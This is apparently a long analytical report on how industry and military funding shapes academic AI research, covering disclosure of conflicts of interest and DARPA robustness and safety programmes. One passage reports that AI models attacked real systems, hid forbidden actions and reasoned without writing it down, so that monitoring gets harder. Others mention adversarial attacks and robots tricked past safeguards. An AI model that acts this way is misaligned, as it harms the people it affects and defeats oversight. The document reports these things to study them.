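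Strauss and colleagues sorted papers by employer, not by funder, so their findings are not evidence about academics funded by companies or militaries. Companies may fund academics to do the same kind of research as their own staff, or to do research their staff leave out. Google DeepMind's support for research on interacting agents suggests that the second happens. In that case, company-funded academic papers would be quite unlike the company's own.

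### A change of plan at Anthropic

Anthropic's decision to move its interpretability team away from fully explaining how models work offers a chance to measure a company's influence on academic topics. Lindsey announced the change on 3 December 2026 and gave several reasons. Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and Anthropic needs to find out why. Models are also getting better at solving problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading what they write is becoming less useful. OpenAI has reported a similar decline in how easily it can monitor GPT-6 Astra. The change also fits Anthropic's comparative advantage, because it can investigate incidents and monitor its newest models much more easily than any university can.

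It is far too early to tell how academics will respond. They might follow Anthropic towards monitoring, because that is where the jobs and the well-known papers will be. They might instead take over the reverse-engineering work it has left, since they can do this on small open models without a company's help. Or they might carry on as before.

A simple count of academic papers before and after the announcement would be misleading. Lindsey says the team's priorities shifted over the previous year, so people close to it would have known long before December. Academics also have the same reasons as Anthropic to worry about unwritten reasoning, and many would probably have turned to monitoring without its example. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier, when Nanda and colleagues explained that they now chose problems based on their comparative advantage.

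That earlier announcement may provide a better test. Google DeepMind said it was "excited for more in the field to embrace pragmatism" and published a list of problems to work on. It called the interpretability of models that reason in long written chains "extremely neglected". Researchers could check whether academic work on the listed problems grew faster in 2026 than work on similar unlisted problems. Google DeepMind may have listed problems that were about to get more attention anyway, so the comparison should use unlisted problems on which work was growing at the same rate before December 2025.

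The most useful way to test Anthropic's influence would be to compare academics who have had different degrees of contact with the company. Some have held its fellowships or written papers with its staff. Others use its free tools, such as the code and trained translators that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released for popular open models. If these academics turn to monitoring sooner than others who had worked on the same questions, Anthropic probably influenced them, although people who seek out a company may already share its interests. The comparison should be based on researchers' methods rather than the wording of their abstracts, since researchers can describe the same work in new terms.

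## Undisclosed ties between academics and technology companies

Published papers don't reliably show which academics have worked with Anthropic, because authors often leave out their ties to companies. This makes it harder to compare those academics with academics who haven't worked with the company.

Such ties can create a *conflict of interest*. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) uses a standard definition: someone has a conflict of interest if others rely on her judgement and she also has an interest that tends to make that judgement less reliable. The term describes her situation and implies no misconduct. A judge who owns shares in a company has a conflict of interest in a case about that company, even if she rules against it. A professor with a Google grant who tests a Google model has one too, even if her results are correct. Failing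 to declare the grant is a separate issue, and could be due to dishonesty, carelessness or a sincere belief that the grant doesn't matter.

### Ties in social media research

The most thorough search for undisclosed ties covers research on social media. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman et al.) examines 295 articles by 1,210 authors in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. It identifies authors who had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, received money from them, or written papers with their employees. It calls ties *disclosable* if they fell within the journal's own period for declaring competing interests: three years at *Nature*, four at *PNAS* and five at *Science*.

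| | Share of the 295 articles |
|---|---|
| At least one author works for a company | 8% |
| The authors declare a competing interest | 13% |
| A reader could find a tie somewhere in the article | 20% |
| Public records show a disclosable tie | 49% |

The difference between the last two rows is the "nearly one-third" in the headline of UC Irvine's *Nearly one-third of social media research has undisclosed ties to industry* (2026). Of the 227 articles whose authors explicitly declared no competing interests, 42% had a disclosable tie.

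The definition of a tie is broad. If a sociologist finishes a paper with a former student who has just joined Microsoft, any article she writes about Facebook in the next few years counts as tied to industry, even if no company has paid her. Collaboration was the most common kind of tie. But the mix of funding and collaboration was about the same among disclosed and undisclosed ties, whereas funding would be rarer among the undisclosed ones if authors were leaving out only trivial collaborations.

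An article counts as tied if even one of its authors has a tie. Only 21% of authors had a disclosable tie, but a team of four randomly chosen from such a group would include at least one tied author 61% of the time (1 − 0.79⁴). Reporting that half of articles have ties therefore sounds more alarming than reporting that a fifth of authors do, though both describe the same field.

Company support was very unevenly spread. The study measured it in company-years, so three years of support from both Meta and Google counts as six. The top 10% of authors had 79% of the total and averaged about ten company-years each, and one person had 33. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1 when one person has everything, was 0.92. Much of this inequality is due to most authors having little or no support. If 21% of authors had shared all the support equally and the rest had none,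 the coefficient would still have been 0.79.

The supported researchers are also prominent. Authors with three or more of these articles were likely to have a tie, and those with six or more almost always did. Companies may seek out successful academics, or company data may help academics succeed. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Editors and reviewers

Academics also decide which papers journals publish. The study identified 80 academic editors who had handled 167 of the articles, and 34% of these editors had a disclosable tie. This figure is not directly comparable with the 21% for authors, because the study also searched the editors' CVs but not the authors'. None of the published articles mentioned the editors' ties, though the editors may have told the journals privately.

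Editors with ties to technology companies handled articles by their own current or recent co-authors, which journals normally forbid. These made up about 11% of the articles they handled, or only about six articles. Editors without ties handled no such articles.

The study's most striking estimate is that 79.9% of the articles had a tie through an author, an editor or a reviewer. Reviewers are usually anonymous, but 49 articles named a total of 82, and 29.9% of these had a disclosable tie. For articles with no known tie through an author or editor, the study assumed two reviewers, each with the same 29.9% chance of having one:

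1 − (1 − 0.299)² = 0.51

About half of the apparently independent articles would therefore have had a tied reviewer. The paper states that 194 articles had a known author or editor tie, but that would make the total 83%. A count of about 174 would make it 79.9% and fit the study's other figures better, so 194 is probably a misprint.

The assumption about reviewers is a bigger problem than the misprint. Reviewers who agree to be named may be unusual, and 82 is a small sample. Articles by authors without ties may also tend to go to reviewers without ties, because both probably work in the same subfield. That would make the estimate too high, while ties missing from public records would make it too low. The paper also goes too far in concluding that at most one article in five was free of industry *influence*. A reviewer who once wrote a paper with a Google employee has a tie to Google, but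 the tie may not have affected her review.

### What researchers with ties study

The study grouped the articles into five topics according to the works they cited. Industry ties were unusually common in research on people sharing misinformation, much of which tests how people respond to false headlines. They were rare in research on "platform dynamics" and about as common as expected in research on mental health, political behaviour and social networks.

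Distraction would produce this pattern, in which more research effort goes into users' choices than into the platforms. But the label "platform dynamics" may be misleading, because the words that distinguished this group of articles were about network structure. Some of the articles may be mathematical studies of how information spreads, which reveal little about whether a company's algorithm does harm. The shortage of data on companies' algorithms could also explain the pattern.

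The misinformation articles received half as many citations each as those on platform dynamics, but there were nearly twice as many of them, so the two topics had similar total citations. The misinformation research got considerably more public attention. If companies did increase the number of misinformation articles, they made the topic more prominent without making the typical article more influential among scientists.

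### How much public records miss

The editors' CVs also provided a test of the public records. Only 14% (plausible range 5% to 25%) of the years in which a company had funded an editor appeared in published funding statements or the companies' own lists of awards. Meta and Google accounted for most of the missing years.

This affects every study that identifies company funding from acknowledgements. Gnewuch and colleagues found company funding in 10% of papers at leading AI conferences, which is safer to treat as a minimum. Dividing that figure by 0.14 would not give a reliable estimate of the true share, because the 14% refers to years of funding rather than papers, and a CV can include gifts that supported no particular paper. The editors of elite journals may also differ from typical AI researchers. Many of the missing years belong to people with other ties on record, so finding those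 years would add few new names. Acknowledgements are an especially poor guide to how many researchers have company support.

Missing records also distort comparisons between funded and unfunded researchers. In a hypothetical example, companies fund 40 of 100 researchers, but public records identify only 10 of them. Half of the funded researchers study users instead of algorithms, compared with 20% of the unfunded ones. Anyone relying on the records would count the 30 undisclosed cases as unfunded and find that 30% of the unfunded group study users. The difference would appear to be 20 percentage points instead of 30. For the same reason, the small differences that Gnewuch and colleagues found between company-funded and publicly funded papers could be underestimates. If researchers who hide their funding differ from those who declare it, the error could go in either direction.

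### Ties in AI research

Bosten and Kleinberg counted conflicts of interest in 58,687 papers on language processing from 2000 to 2024 and found that 27.65% had at least one author with a company affiliation. The share stayed below 25% from 2002 to 2018, then rose to a peak of 36% in 2022. The share was 35% at EMNLP and 32% at ACL, two leading conferences on language processing, but 18% at workshops. Company staff wrote 1,574 papers without outside co-authors, so about nine in ten papers with a company author were collaborations.

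These numbers count affiliations printed on the papers, so they don't measure undisclosed ties. They also depend heavily on how researchers classify papers and affiliations. Aitken and colleagues put the share for 2022 at only 13.3%. If 36% is closer to the truth, that is another reason to doubt their estimate of how heavily language researchers rely on companies.

Abdalla and Abdalla (2021), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, searched the CVs and websites of 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Among the 149 whose funding they could determine, 52% had at some point received money directly from a large technology company. The figure rose to 84% when support during their doctorates and any past job, including internships, were counted. For professors who had published on AI ethics, the two figures were 58% and 97%.

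Those percentages leave out professors whose funding was unknown, who made up 44% of the first count. Including them would put the 52% figure anywhere from 29%, if none had received company money, to 73%, if all had. The 97% figure represents 32 of 33 people, and an internship many years earlier was enough to be counted among the 32. Professors who wrote about ethics were as likely to have had direct funding as AI professors in general (58% in both cases). Companies may therefore have been supporting AI research broadly rather than singling out potential critics.

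"The Grey Hoodie Project" takes its title from Project Whitecoat, a secret tobacco industry programme to recruit sympathetic scientists. Abdalla and Abdalla compare the two industries' methods, such as funding research in response to public criticism. They admit that the comparison is imperfect, because most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and because it is much harder to show that an algorithm damages democracy than that smoking kills. Documents released through lawsuits exposed the tobacco companies' motives. No similar set of documents exists for technology companies, so Abdalla and Abdalla do not claim that these companies influence academics on purpose.

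Abdalla and Abdalla say they chose the comparison partly because it provokes a "negative gut reaction" that makes readers take conflicts of interest seriously. The comparison may persuade readers and is useful for suggesting where to look, but it isn't evidence. Their best-documented example of interference, Google telling scientists to "strike a positive tone", concerned Google's own employees, so it doesn't establish that the company treated academics the same way.

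### What AI conferences require

AI researchers publish mainly at conferences, whose disclosure rules differ widely. NeurIPS (2026) requires researchers with accepted papers to state who funded the work and declare other relevant financial relationships from the past 36 months. NeurIPS's *Funding Transparency Statement* covers donated chips and cloud computing. Neither document mentions early access to an unreleased model, which can matter more to evaluation research than donated chips or computing.

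ICML is another large machine learning conference. Its *Peer-review Ethics* requires authors to declare conflicts when they submit a paper, and gives the example of industry funding for work that evaluates the funder's own product. The programme chairs see this information, but reviewers normally don't, because it could reveal who wrote the paper. The final version must include a brief statement for readers.

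Bosten and Kleinberg criticised ACL, the main professional society for language processing, for not requiring a conflict of interest statement from authors, and proposed a simple checkbox. *ACL Policy on Publication Ethics* (Cahill, Derczynski and Jaidka, 2024) now requires authors to disclose relevant affiliations and relationships when they submit a paper, but these disclosures are confidential, so readers cannot see them.

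Two other conferences require authors to disclose their use of AI but not their financial ties. ICLR, a large machine learning conference, requires a statement on AI use, while the ethics statement, where authors could mention sponsorship, is optional. Its code of ethics tells researchers to report possible conflicts of interest, but describes itself as a set of principles and not as prescriptive. ACM FAccT (2026), the guide for a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, also makes the AI statement compulsory and the competing interests statement optional. In 2022, the conference announced that authors would soon have to describe each funder's role in designing the study, analysing the data and approving the manuscript.

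The rules for reviewers mostly concern personal and institutional ties. NeurIPS bars people from reviewing papers by recent co-authors or by anyone who has had the same employer in the past three years. Part-time consulting counts as employment, but a research grant does not. A professor whose laboratory is funded by Google could therefore review a paper that criticises a Google model without disclosing the funding. ACL has similar rules, plus a general clause about other circumstances that could cause bias. That clause could cover a grant, but reviewers must decide for themselves whether it does.

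### What disclosure can correct

A reader who knows that a company paid for a favourable test of its own model can examine the method more closely or wait for someone else to repeat the test. An editor can look for a reviewer without ties, and a public agency can fund researchers who have no company support. These responses depend on accurate disclosure, which rules alone don't ensure. *Science*, *Nature* and *PNAS* had disclosure rules, yet the January 2026 study found no clear sign that authors were becoming more likely to follow them. A contract can also forbid researchers to name a funder, as happened for a time with FrontierMath, a mathematics test that OpenAI paid for.

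Bak-Coleman wants journals to audit the social media research they have published and correct the record, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Nearly one-third of social media research has undisclosed ties to industry* (2026). AI conferences could check a random sample of funding statements against authors' CVs, which would also show whether public records miss as much in AI as they do in social media research. More specific statements would also help. The January study's declaration is a good model because it lists both Microsoft's support for a research centre to which two of the authors belong and the conference accommodation that Google and Meta paid for.

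Funding statements also leave out some kinds of dependence. *Reply to González-Bailón et al* argues that findings become harder to replicate when academics rely on a platform's own system for classifying content, and that reviewers cannot assess such work properly if the authors don't disclose this reliance. An AI evaluation that uses a company's private scoring system would have the same problem, even if a government funded it entirely.

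Even full disclosure can't undo selection, because the sponsor has changed which studies exist. In the earlier example of ten laboratories testing for a fault, 40% of studies found it before the sponsor arrived and 24% did in the end. If every sponsored laboratory had declared its funding, a reader who counted all the studies would still get 24%. A reader who excluded the sponsored studies would be left only with method A and get 60%. Neither could recover the original 40%.

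Abdalla and Abdalla want more than disclosure. They argue that people who study technology's effects on society should be financially independent of technology companies, but that company money may be acceptable for work on technical problems. Some AI safety research falls into both categories. Testing whether a model deceives its users, for example, is both a technical problem and a study of a product's effects. A strict rule requiring financial independence would also exclude many of the people who know the subject best. In social media research, it would have excluded nearly everyone who published often in the top journals.

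## What defence agencies mean by basic research

Military funding of university research is easier to see than company funding, because defence agencies publish their calls for proposals. People argue mostly about what the research is for. Many academics accept military grants for *basic research*, which seeks knowledge without aiming at a particular product, because they regard it as separate from weapons. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) examines the US military's funding calls and argues that the separation is weaker than academics think.

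### The budget categories

The US Department of Defense sorts its research and development spending into numbered categories. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Science and Technology Funding* gives the official definitions of the first three.

- *Basic research* (6.1) is study aimed at greater knowledge "without specific applications towards processes or products in mind", in fields "related to long-term national security needs".
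- *Applied research* (6.2) looks for ways to meet "a recognized and specific need".
- *Advanced technology development* (6.3) builds parts of systems and tests them in prototypes.

A mathematician who works out how far a small change to a picture can alter a neural network's answer is doing basic research. A colleague who uses her result to make drone cameras harder to fool is doing applied research, and an engineer who flies the new camera on a test drone is doing advanced technology development. The definition of basic research excludes work aimed at a specific product but allows a military motive, so the mathematician's work counts as basic even if the army paid for it in the hope of better drones.

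These labels affect how openly universities can work. According to Probasco and Toney (2024), in *A Quantitative Assessment of Department of Defense S&T Publication Collaborations*, the US Department of Defense's guidance is to leave basic and applied research unrestricted as far as possible, but it often classifies the results of later stages. Sponsors of applied research are more likely than sponsors of basic research to limit publication or the involvement of foreign researchers. In 2016, universities carried out nearly half of the department's $2.2 billion of basic research.

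The line between the categories is blurred, however. The National Research Council's *Assessment of Department of Defense Basic Research* (2005), which drew on interviews with about 140 research managers and scientists, found no significant misuse of the basic research budget, but concluded that asking whether a scientist has an application in mind is a useless test. Many university researchers didn't know whether basic or applied funds paid for their work, so they could hardly have relied on the distinction to feel comfortable about doing it.

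Carnegie Mellon University gets 42% of its research funding from the Department of Defense, and only two universities receive more defence money, according to Widder and colleagues. By default, Carnegie Mellon accepts such funding only if its researchers can publish freely. It sends most restricted work to semi-autonomous units outside its academic departments. Its School of Computer Science also distinguishes weapons research from other military research, and counted an autonomous tactical vehicle called Crusher as "non-weapons" because the university had not built any weapons onto it. These rules protect openness fairly well, but freely published results can still be used in weapons.

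### Who paid for academic computing

Military money helped create the field. In the 1950s the Department of Defense paid for about a quarter of the transistor research at Bell Laboratories, according to the National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999). By the early 1960s the department was the largest funder of advanced computer science.

Academics were already using the idea of basic research to justify defence funding by 1969, when Harvard and MIT planned a joint project on computer methods for the social sciences. Radicals picketed the project as a tool of American power. The Harvard Crimson's *Social Science for Social Control* (1971) recounts that liberals accepted the work as "value-neutral" basic research but worried about the ethics of taking defence funds. The Harvard faculty voted to keep the university out of the project but let individual professors join.

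For two decades the military paid for most AI research without tying it to particular products. That changed in 1983 with DARPA's Strategic Computing programme, which promised a self-driving land vehicle, an assistant for pilots and a system for managing battles (*Computing, research, and war*). According to the Good Science Project, Robert Kahn, who conceived the programme, had wanted something broader, but it was not considered sellable in Washington. His colleague Robert Cooper therefore built the pitch around the three military systems, which he also hoped would give the research a clearer direction.

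Theoretical computer scientists soon asked whether military funding was skewing their field. A committee from their group within the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computing, issued a preliminary report on federal funding. *Does DOD Funding Skew Computer Science Research?*, an article in The Scientist, summarises the report. Funding from the four main federal sources had grown from just over $50 million in 1976 to more than $500 million, but the committee had serious questions about the influence that came with the military's very large contribution.

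Clark Thompson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued in 1986 that military agencies now directed most academic research in computer science, because the NSF's share of funding for basic academic work in the field had fallen from 69% in 1976 to about 31% in 1985. He thought theory was especially vulnerable. Most of Berkeley's theorists had just taken a 15% cut in their NSF grant, which he read as a message to apply to the military. He also thought dependence on military funding kept computer scientists quiet about large military projects they doubted, since criticising a project could cost the whole field money.

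Thompson's percentages show who paid for the research, not who directed it. Civilian spending can also rise while its share falls. If a field's budget grows tenfold and the civilian share drops from 69% to 31%, civilian spending still grows to about four and a half times its original level. The cut at Berkeley is better evidence of pressure on theorists, though it is a single case.

He wrongly feared that the military would absorb the ARPANET, DARPA's early computer network, and leave civilians with a jumble of incompatible private systems. Instead, the Internet grew out of the ARPANET and later programmes run by the NSF, the civilian agency he had wanted to take the lead. The military also stopped being the dominant funder. By 2001 the Department of Defense provided 17% of federal funding for basic university research in computer science and mathematics, and the NSF provided 75%.

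### From patient money to benchmarks

A funder can also influence a field by how it measures success. Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 researchers about the history of language processing for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*. Senior academics remembered "patient money" from DARPA, which came with no deliverables or statement of work. Researchers showed small demonstrations and impressed one another by getting a machine to do something no machine had done before.

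Benchmarks, shared tests that let researchers compare systems by score, spread in the late 1990s and early 2000s. DARPA made good scores a condition of funding. One interviewee credited this to Anthony Tether, who became DARPA's director in 2001 and wanted new measurements every year. Some interviewees regretted the change because funders neglected ideas that did not score well immediately, including neural networks. Others welcomed it, saying that comparing scores helped people exchange ideas and exposed elegant methods that didn't work.

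Widder and colleagues cite these interviews as showing that the military's switch to benchmarks changed the course of language research. Gururaja and Widder worked on both papers. The claim is plausible, but the interviews can't establish how much of the change DARPA caused. DARPA probably accelerated a change that had several causes. Benchmarks were spreading before Tether arrived, and interviewees also credited new statistical methods and the growth of the field, which had become too big for people to judge work by reputation. The patient funding may also have run out earlier. Thompson was already complaining in 1986 that a single defence grant no longer covered everything from AI to theory.

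### Reading the funding calls

For *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder and colleagues began with 46,175 calls from grants.gov, the US government's public database of grant opportunities. They kept the 9,292 from the Department of Defense, then discarded everything that wasn't a PDF, which left 7,187 documents from late 2007 to late 2023. They explored these documents with three tools.

1. A search engine found documents by keyword, date and agency.
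2. A clustering program grouped calls with nearly identical titles. It counted the single-character changes needed to turn one title into another, so "Fellowship 2019" and "Fellowship 2020", which are two changes apart, would go together. This revealed programmes that recur from year to year.
3. A topic model sorted passages into 40 themes, much as Klinger and colleagues had sorted AI papers.

They used the tools to help choose what to read, but the conclusions come from their own interpretation. They describe the analysis as indicative and did not count how often each pattern occurs.

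The Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship, the Department of Defense's leading award for individual basic researchers, is the clearest example of what defence agencies mean by basic research. In 2024 the department chose 11 fellows and promised them up to $33 million, or about $3 million each. That year's call for applications invites "ambitious 'blue sky' research" and quotes the official definition of basic research. It also lists aims such as creating revolutionary military capabilities, training students for the defence workforce and building long-term relationships between universities and the department. Its neuroscience section suggests that research on neural activity could lead to devices connecting soldiers' brains with AI agents.

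Widder and colleagues infer that the department ranks even basic research proposals partly by military relevance. Applicants therefore learn to think about their research problems as the military does. Widder and colleagues also say the label "basic" gives researchers "moral wiggle room", because it lets them treat their work as unconnected to its eventual use.

"Basic Research, Lethal Effects" describes a formula in funding calls that it names the "one small problem" caveat. Officials praise a technique, point out a limitation that matters in realistic conditions, and offer money to overcome it, so that both successes and failures justify more funding. A 2021 call, for example, praised the success of reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it) at chess and Go, then questioned whether it would work on practical problems.

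This formula does not seem especially military. Anyone who asks for research, including a cancer charity, has to explain why a subject is promising and why it is unfinished. The 36,883 calls from other agencies that Widder and colleagues filtered out would have made a good comparison group. If civilian agencies use the formula just as often, it is more a convention of writing funding calls than a sign of militarism.

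### From a call to a research project

The study provides good evidence of what the military wants but much weaker evidence of what researchers do. Widder and colleagues quote the aims of the fellowship but not its scoring rules, so it is unclear how much weight reviewers give to military relevance. A call for proposals may also lead to no grants. In its *Class of 2025 Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship (VBFF) Program* (2024), the Office of Naval Research reserves the right to fund "all, some, or none" of the proposals. Full applications to Minerva, the Department of Defense's social science programme, were due on 28 February 2025, and within two weeks the department announced that it was scrapping its social science research.

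Even a successful applicant may do the research she had already planned and only add a paragraph about the battlefield to her proposal. Mancuso and Broström studied non-military funding calls in Sweden and found that applicants' later publications moved only slightly towards the topic of the call.

Researchers also influence the calls. Widder and colleagues call the relationship "mutual enlistment", and some of their best evidence suggests that the military was following academic trends. New techniques tended to appear in the calls shortly after they became prominent in universities. In 2017 and 2018, as deep learning was taking over the field, officials complained of its "crippling fragility", and some calls forbade applicants to use it. By 2024, AI appeared throughout the fellowship call, in topics from applied mathematics to materials science.

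A stronger study would trace particular funding calls through to the awards and the resulting papers. *Department of Defense R&D in the University* describes an old precedent, a review of about 100 defence projects at Stanford that compared each project's military aims with its scientific ones and included comments from the researchers. A modern version could also compare winners' papers from before and after the award, to separate the funding's effect on their research from the agencies' choice of whom to fund.

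Publication counts don't measure defence funding of academic AI research. Probasco and Toney found 136,008 papers from 2000 to 2021 with at least one author from a defence laboratory or an affiliated research centre. Of the 100,158 they examined more closely, about 31% had a co-author from outside the defence system, and 83% of those included an academic. But the count covers every subject, and military medical institutions were among the most prolific publishers. It also leaves out papers by professors who have defence grants but no co-author in a defence institution, the group Widder and colleagues write about.

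The moral part of their argument needs less evidence than the part about steering, because a professor whose topic never changed can still produce something that improves a weapon. Universities advertise this when they ask for money. *Six Critical U.S. Military Technologies*, from the Association of American Universities, credits research on deep learning at Stanford and robotics at Carnegie Mellon with laying the foundations for high-speed weapons and targeting tools. Universities that claim credit for those weapons cannot easily maintain that basic research has nothing to do with them.

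Military funding doesn't necessarily silence critics. Gururaja, who works at Carnegie Mellon and wrote the paper with two others, acknowledges being partly funded by the military.

### Would anyone else have paid?

Defence agencies have supported some research that took decades to produce useful results. *Funding a Revolution* traces the shared minicomputers of the 1970s to earlier work on time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once. DARPA paid for much of that work. The National Research Council says exploratory military research in nuclear physics, solid-state electronics and photonics also led to major new capabilities. Its committee argued that the military should tolerate many projects that produce nothing useful, because a few very large successes make the whole portfolio worthwhile.

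It is harder to establish whether others would have refused to fund this work. The NSF had supported some of the early time-sharing research at MIT, so the military was not the only willing funder. The National Academies also caution that we can't tell from history what directions computing would have taken without federal support. Lists of successes leave out disappointments such as Strategic Computing, which cost more than $1 billion and "over-promised and under-delivered", according to War on the Rocks.

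The military has not always been patient. In 2005 a National Research Council committee found that managers were favouring short-term needs over open-ended exploration because near-term projects were easier to justify. *U.S. Defense dollars for computer science plunge* (Kumagai, 2006) likewise reported that the department was moving money from computer science research to near-term projects with a strictly military focus. The best case for defence funding therefore rests on particular periods and managers. A DARPA grant in 1965 could give a researcher a very different amount of freedom from one in 2005.

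### Priorities in 2025 and 2026

The department has recently moved further towards technologies it can use soon. In 2025 it cut its list of priority technology areas from 14 to six, which include "applied artificial intelligence" and hypersonic weapons. In March of that year it dropped its social science portfolio to focus on technologies it considered essential to defence, according to a press release reproduced in Defence Leaders' *Pentagon Makes Cuts To Prioritise Technologies For Future Battlefield* (2025). Nicholas Evans (2025), one of the researchers affected, lost three defence-funded projects, including one on AI policy funded by the army.

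The president's budget request for 2027 continues the shift. The table combines totals from Southern Illinois University's *FY27 Appropriations* (2026) with applied research figures from the University of Washington's *More Information on the Administration Budget Request* (2026). The third row is the total minus basic and applied research.

| US defence science and technology, $ billion | 2026 | 2027, requested | Change |
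|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research (6.1) | 2.4 | 2.1 | −10% |
| Applied research (6.2) | 7.2 | 6.1 | −15% |
| Advanced technology development (6.3) | 12.2 | 16.9 | +38% |
| Total | 21.8 | 25.2 | +16% |

The FY27 budget request would reduce basic research from 11% of the total to less than 9%, though Congress may well decide otherwise. The same request would cut the NSF by 54.7%, according to Harvard's *President Trump Releases FY27 Budget Request* (2026). If Congress approved both cuts, academics could depend more on the military even though it offered them less money for basic research. Theorists at Berkeley faced a milder version of this problem in the 1980s.

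The department is also attaching more conditions to its funding. In October 2026 it ordered 30 universities to review their ties with foreign institutions or risk losing federal funding, and some cut ties in response (Peck, 2026, *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order*). The order is hard to reconcile with the National Research Council's description of basic research, which includes open communication with other researchers and no restrictions on their nationality.

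### Australia

Australian programmes rely less on the idea of basic research. The Defence Trailblazer, led by the University of Adelaide and the University of New South Wales, aims to produce 100 new defence technologies within four years. *Degrees of Defence* (Stanley, 2025) reports that the government and universities are each contributing A$50 million and that the organisers expect another A$140 million from industry. A separate government accelerator for military technology has A$3.4 billion over ten years. Every public university belongs to the country's main defence research partnership. University research includes drone swarms, navigation without GPS and teamwork between people and machines.

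Stanley wrote the account for SafeGround, a group that campaigns on autonomous weapons, and treats some general robotics research as a step towards them. But Stanley's complaint about secrecy applies to any robotics research the military funds. Australia has no central public database of defence-funded university research, so tracing a project from the military's request to the published result would be much harder there.

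## Safety questions in military-funded AI and robotics

In DARPA's published descriptions of its research programmes, "safe" usually means that a machine does what its operator wants, even when conditions are bad or somebody is trying to fool it. Five programmes since 2017 show the range.

| Programme | What DARPA wanted to know | Planned dates | Universities involved | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
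| Explainable AI (XAI) | Can explanations help people understand an AI system and trust it the right amount? | 2017–2021 | Berkeley, Boston, Brown, Rutgers and others | Experiments on users |
| Assured Autonomy | Can engineers guarantee the safety of vehicles that learn? | 2018–2022 | Berkeley, Vanderbilt, Pennsylvania | Demonstrations on vehicles, with far fewer physical trials |
| GARD | Can a model stay accurate when someone manipulates its inputs? | Four years from 2019 | Chicago, Georgia Tech | Accuracy recovered under attack |
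| ASIMOV | Can a benchmark measure whether an autonomous weapon is ready to act ethically? | Two years from 2024 | New South Wales, Arizona State | Share of scenarios scored, and consistency of the scores |
| SAFRON | Will robots that run on large general-purpose models do only what people tell them to? | One-year awards; call closed January 2025 | None named on DARPA's page | No numerical target |

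Published funding figures are incomplete. Intel described its GARD project with Georgia Tech as a four-year, multimillion-dollar effort. The company CoVar won an $8 million ASIMOV contract, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Military takes on question of when AI is the right thing to do*. SAFRON pays $100,000 to $300,000 for a year of one person's work, so CoVar's contract would cover at least 26 such awards.

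### Safe enough for the mission

DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme addressed a problem that makers of self-driving cars also face. Engineers train part of the vehicle's software on data, but neither the data nor testing can cover every situation the vehicle will meet. Neema (2017), in *Assured Autonomy*, a briefing for applicants, cited a RAND estimate that proving a car safe by driving it could take 11 billion miles and 500 years. DARPA wanted mathematical proofs, simulations and monitoring software to replace most physical testing. Neema's illustrative targets cut the number of physical trials from 10,000–100,000 to 10–100.

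DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* page defines the goal as assurance of a system's "safety and functional correctness", which engineers first establish at the design stage and then keep checking while the system is in use. Functional correctness means that the system does its job. In Neema's example of an unmanned ship, which combines the two goals, researchers would first show that the ship obeys the rules for avoiding collisions and, in the last phase, that it can reliably trail another vessel trying to get away. A civilian harbour authority would have very little interest in the ship's ability to trail another vessel, though it would care a great deal about collision avoidance.

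The early results were useful to civilians too. According to DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020), Berkeley researchers and their partners tested their methods on a small Boeing aircraft as it taxied. The software detected an obstacle and steered round it. When something obscured the camera, the software stopped the aircraft until it was safe to continue.

DARPA's *Safe and Assured Foundation Robots for Open Environments (SAFRON)* comes closest to alignment research. It concerns how far anyone can assure that robots that take orders in ordinary language "will behave only as directed and intended". Such robots could misunderstand their orders, invent facts or be tricked into bypassing their safeguards. DARPA also welcomed negative results that few company sponsors would be as keen to see about their own products, such as a proof that some short instruction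 will always produce a certain bad behaviour.

A robot that obeys an order to hurt a bystander has behaved as directed and intended. DARPA's example of a failure is a robot that doesn't carry out a critical task because it hallucinates. In DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023), the manager of a related programme likewise defines trust as confidence in a system's ability to perform a task.

### Accuracy under attack

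GARD concerned attacks that make a model misread its inputs. DARPA (2019) gave the example of a self-driving car that reads an altered stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit. DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019) sets out two main scores for a new defence:

share of lost accuracy recovered = (M − P) / (N − P)

improvement over existing defences = (M − P) / (B − P)

Suppose a model's accuracy is 90% when nobody attacks it (N), 10% under attack with no defence (P), 34% under attack with an existing defence (B) and 58% under attack with the new one (M). The new defence recovers 48 of the 80 points lost to the attack, or 0.6. The existing defence recovers 24, so the new one does twice as well. DARPA wanted defences to recover more than 0.95 of the loss by the end of the programme, which in this example means an accuracy above 86%.

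DARPA also wanted a hundredfold improvement over existing defences for sound and video. A defence can hardly recover more than all the lost accuracy, so the target was achievable only if existing defences recovered less than 1% of that accuracy.

These scores weight all mistakes equally, so missing a pedestrian counts no more than missing a parked car, although DARPA allowed its evaluators to penalise some errors more heavily in particular scenarios. Little of GARD's technical work was specific to war. DARPA called the programme basic research and excluded military datasets and attacks on military systems, though it also excluded privacy and data theft.

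### Explanations for the person in charge

In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha write that explainable AI is meant to help an "end user" who relies on an AI system's decisions, such as an intelligence analyst deciding which of a system's alerts to pursue or an operator sending an autonomous vehicle on a mission. Eleven teams in the program built systems that explain their decisions, and another studied the psychology of explanation.

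The teams tested each system by giving people a task and comparing how they did with full, partial or no explanations, and with an ordinary system that could not produce explanations. They measured whether users were satisfied, understood the system, did the task better and trusted the system appropriately, which includes distrusting it when it is likely to be wrong.

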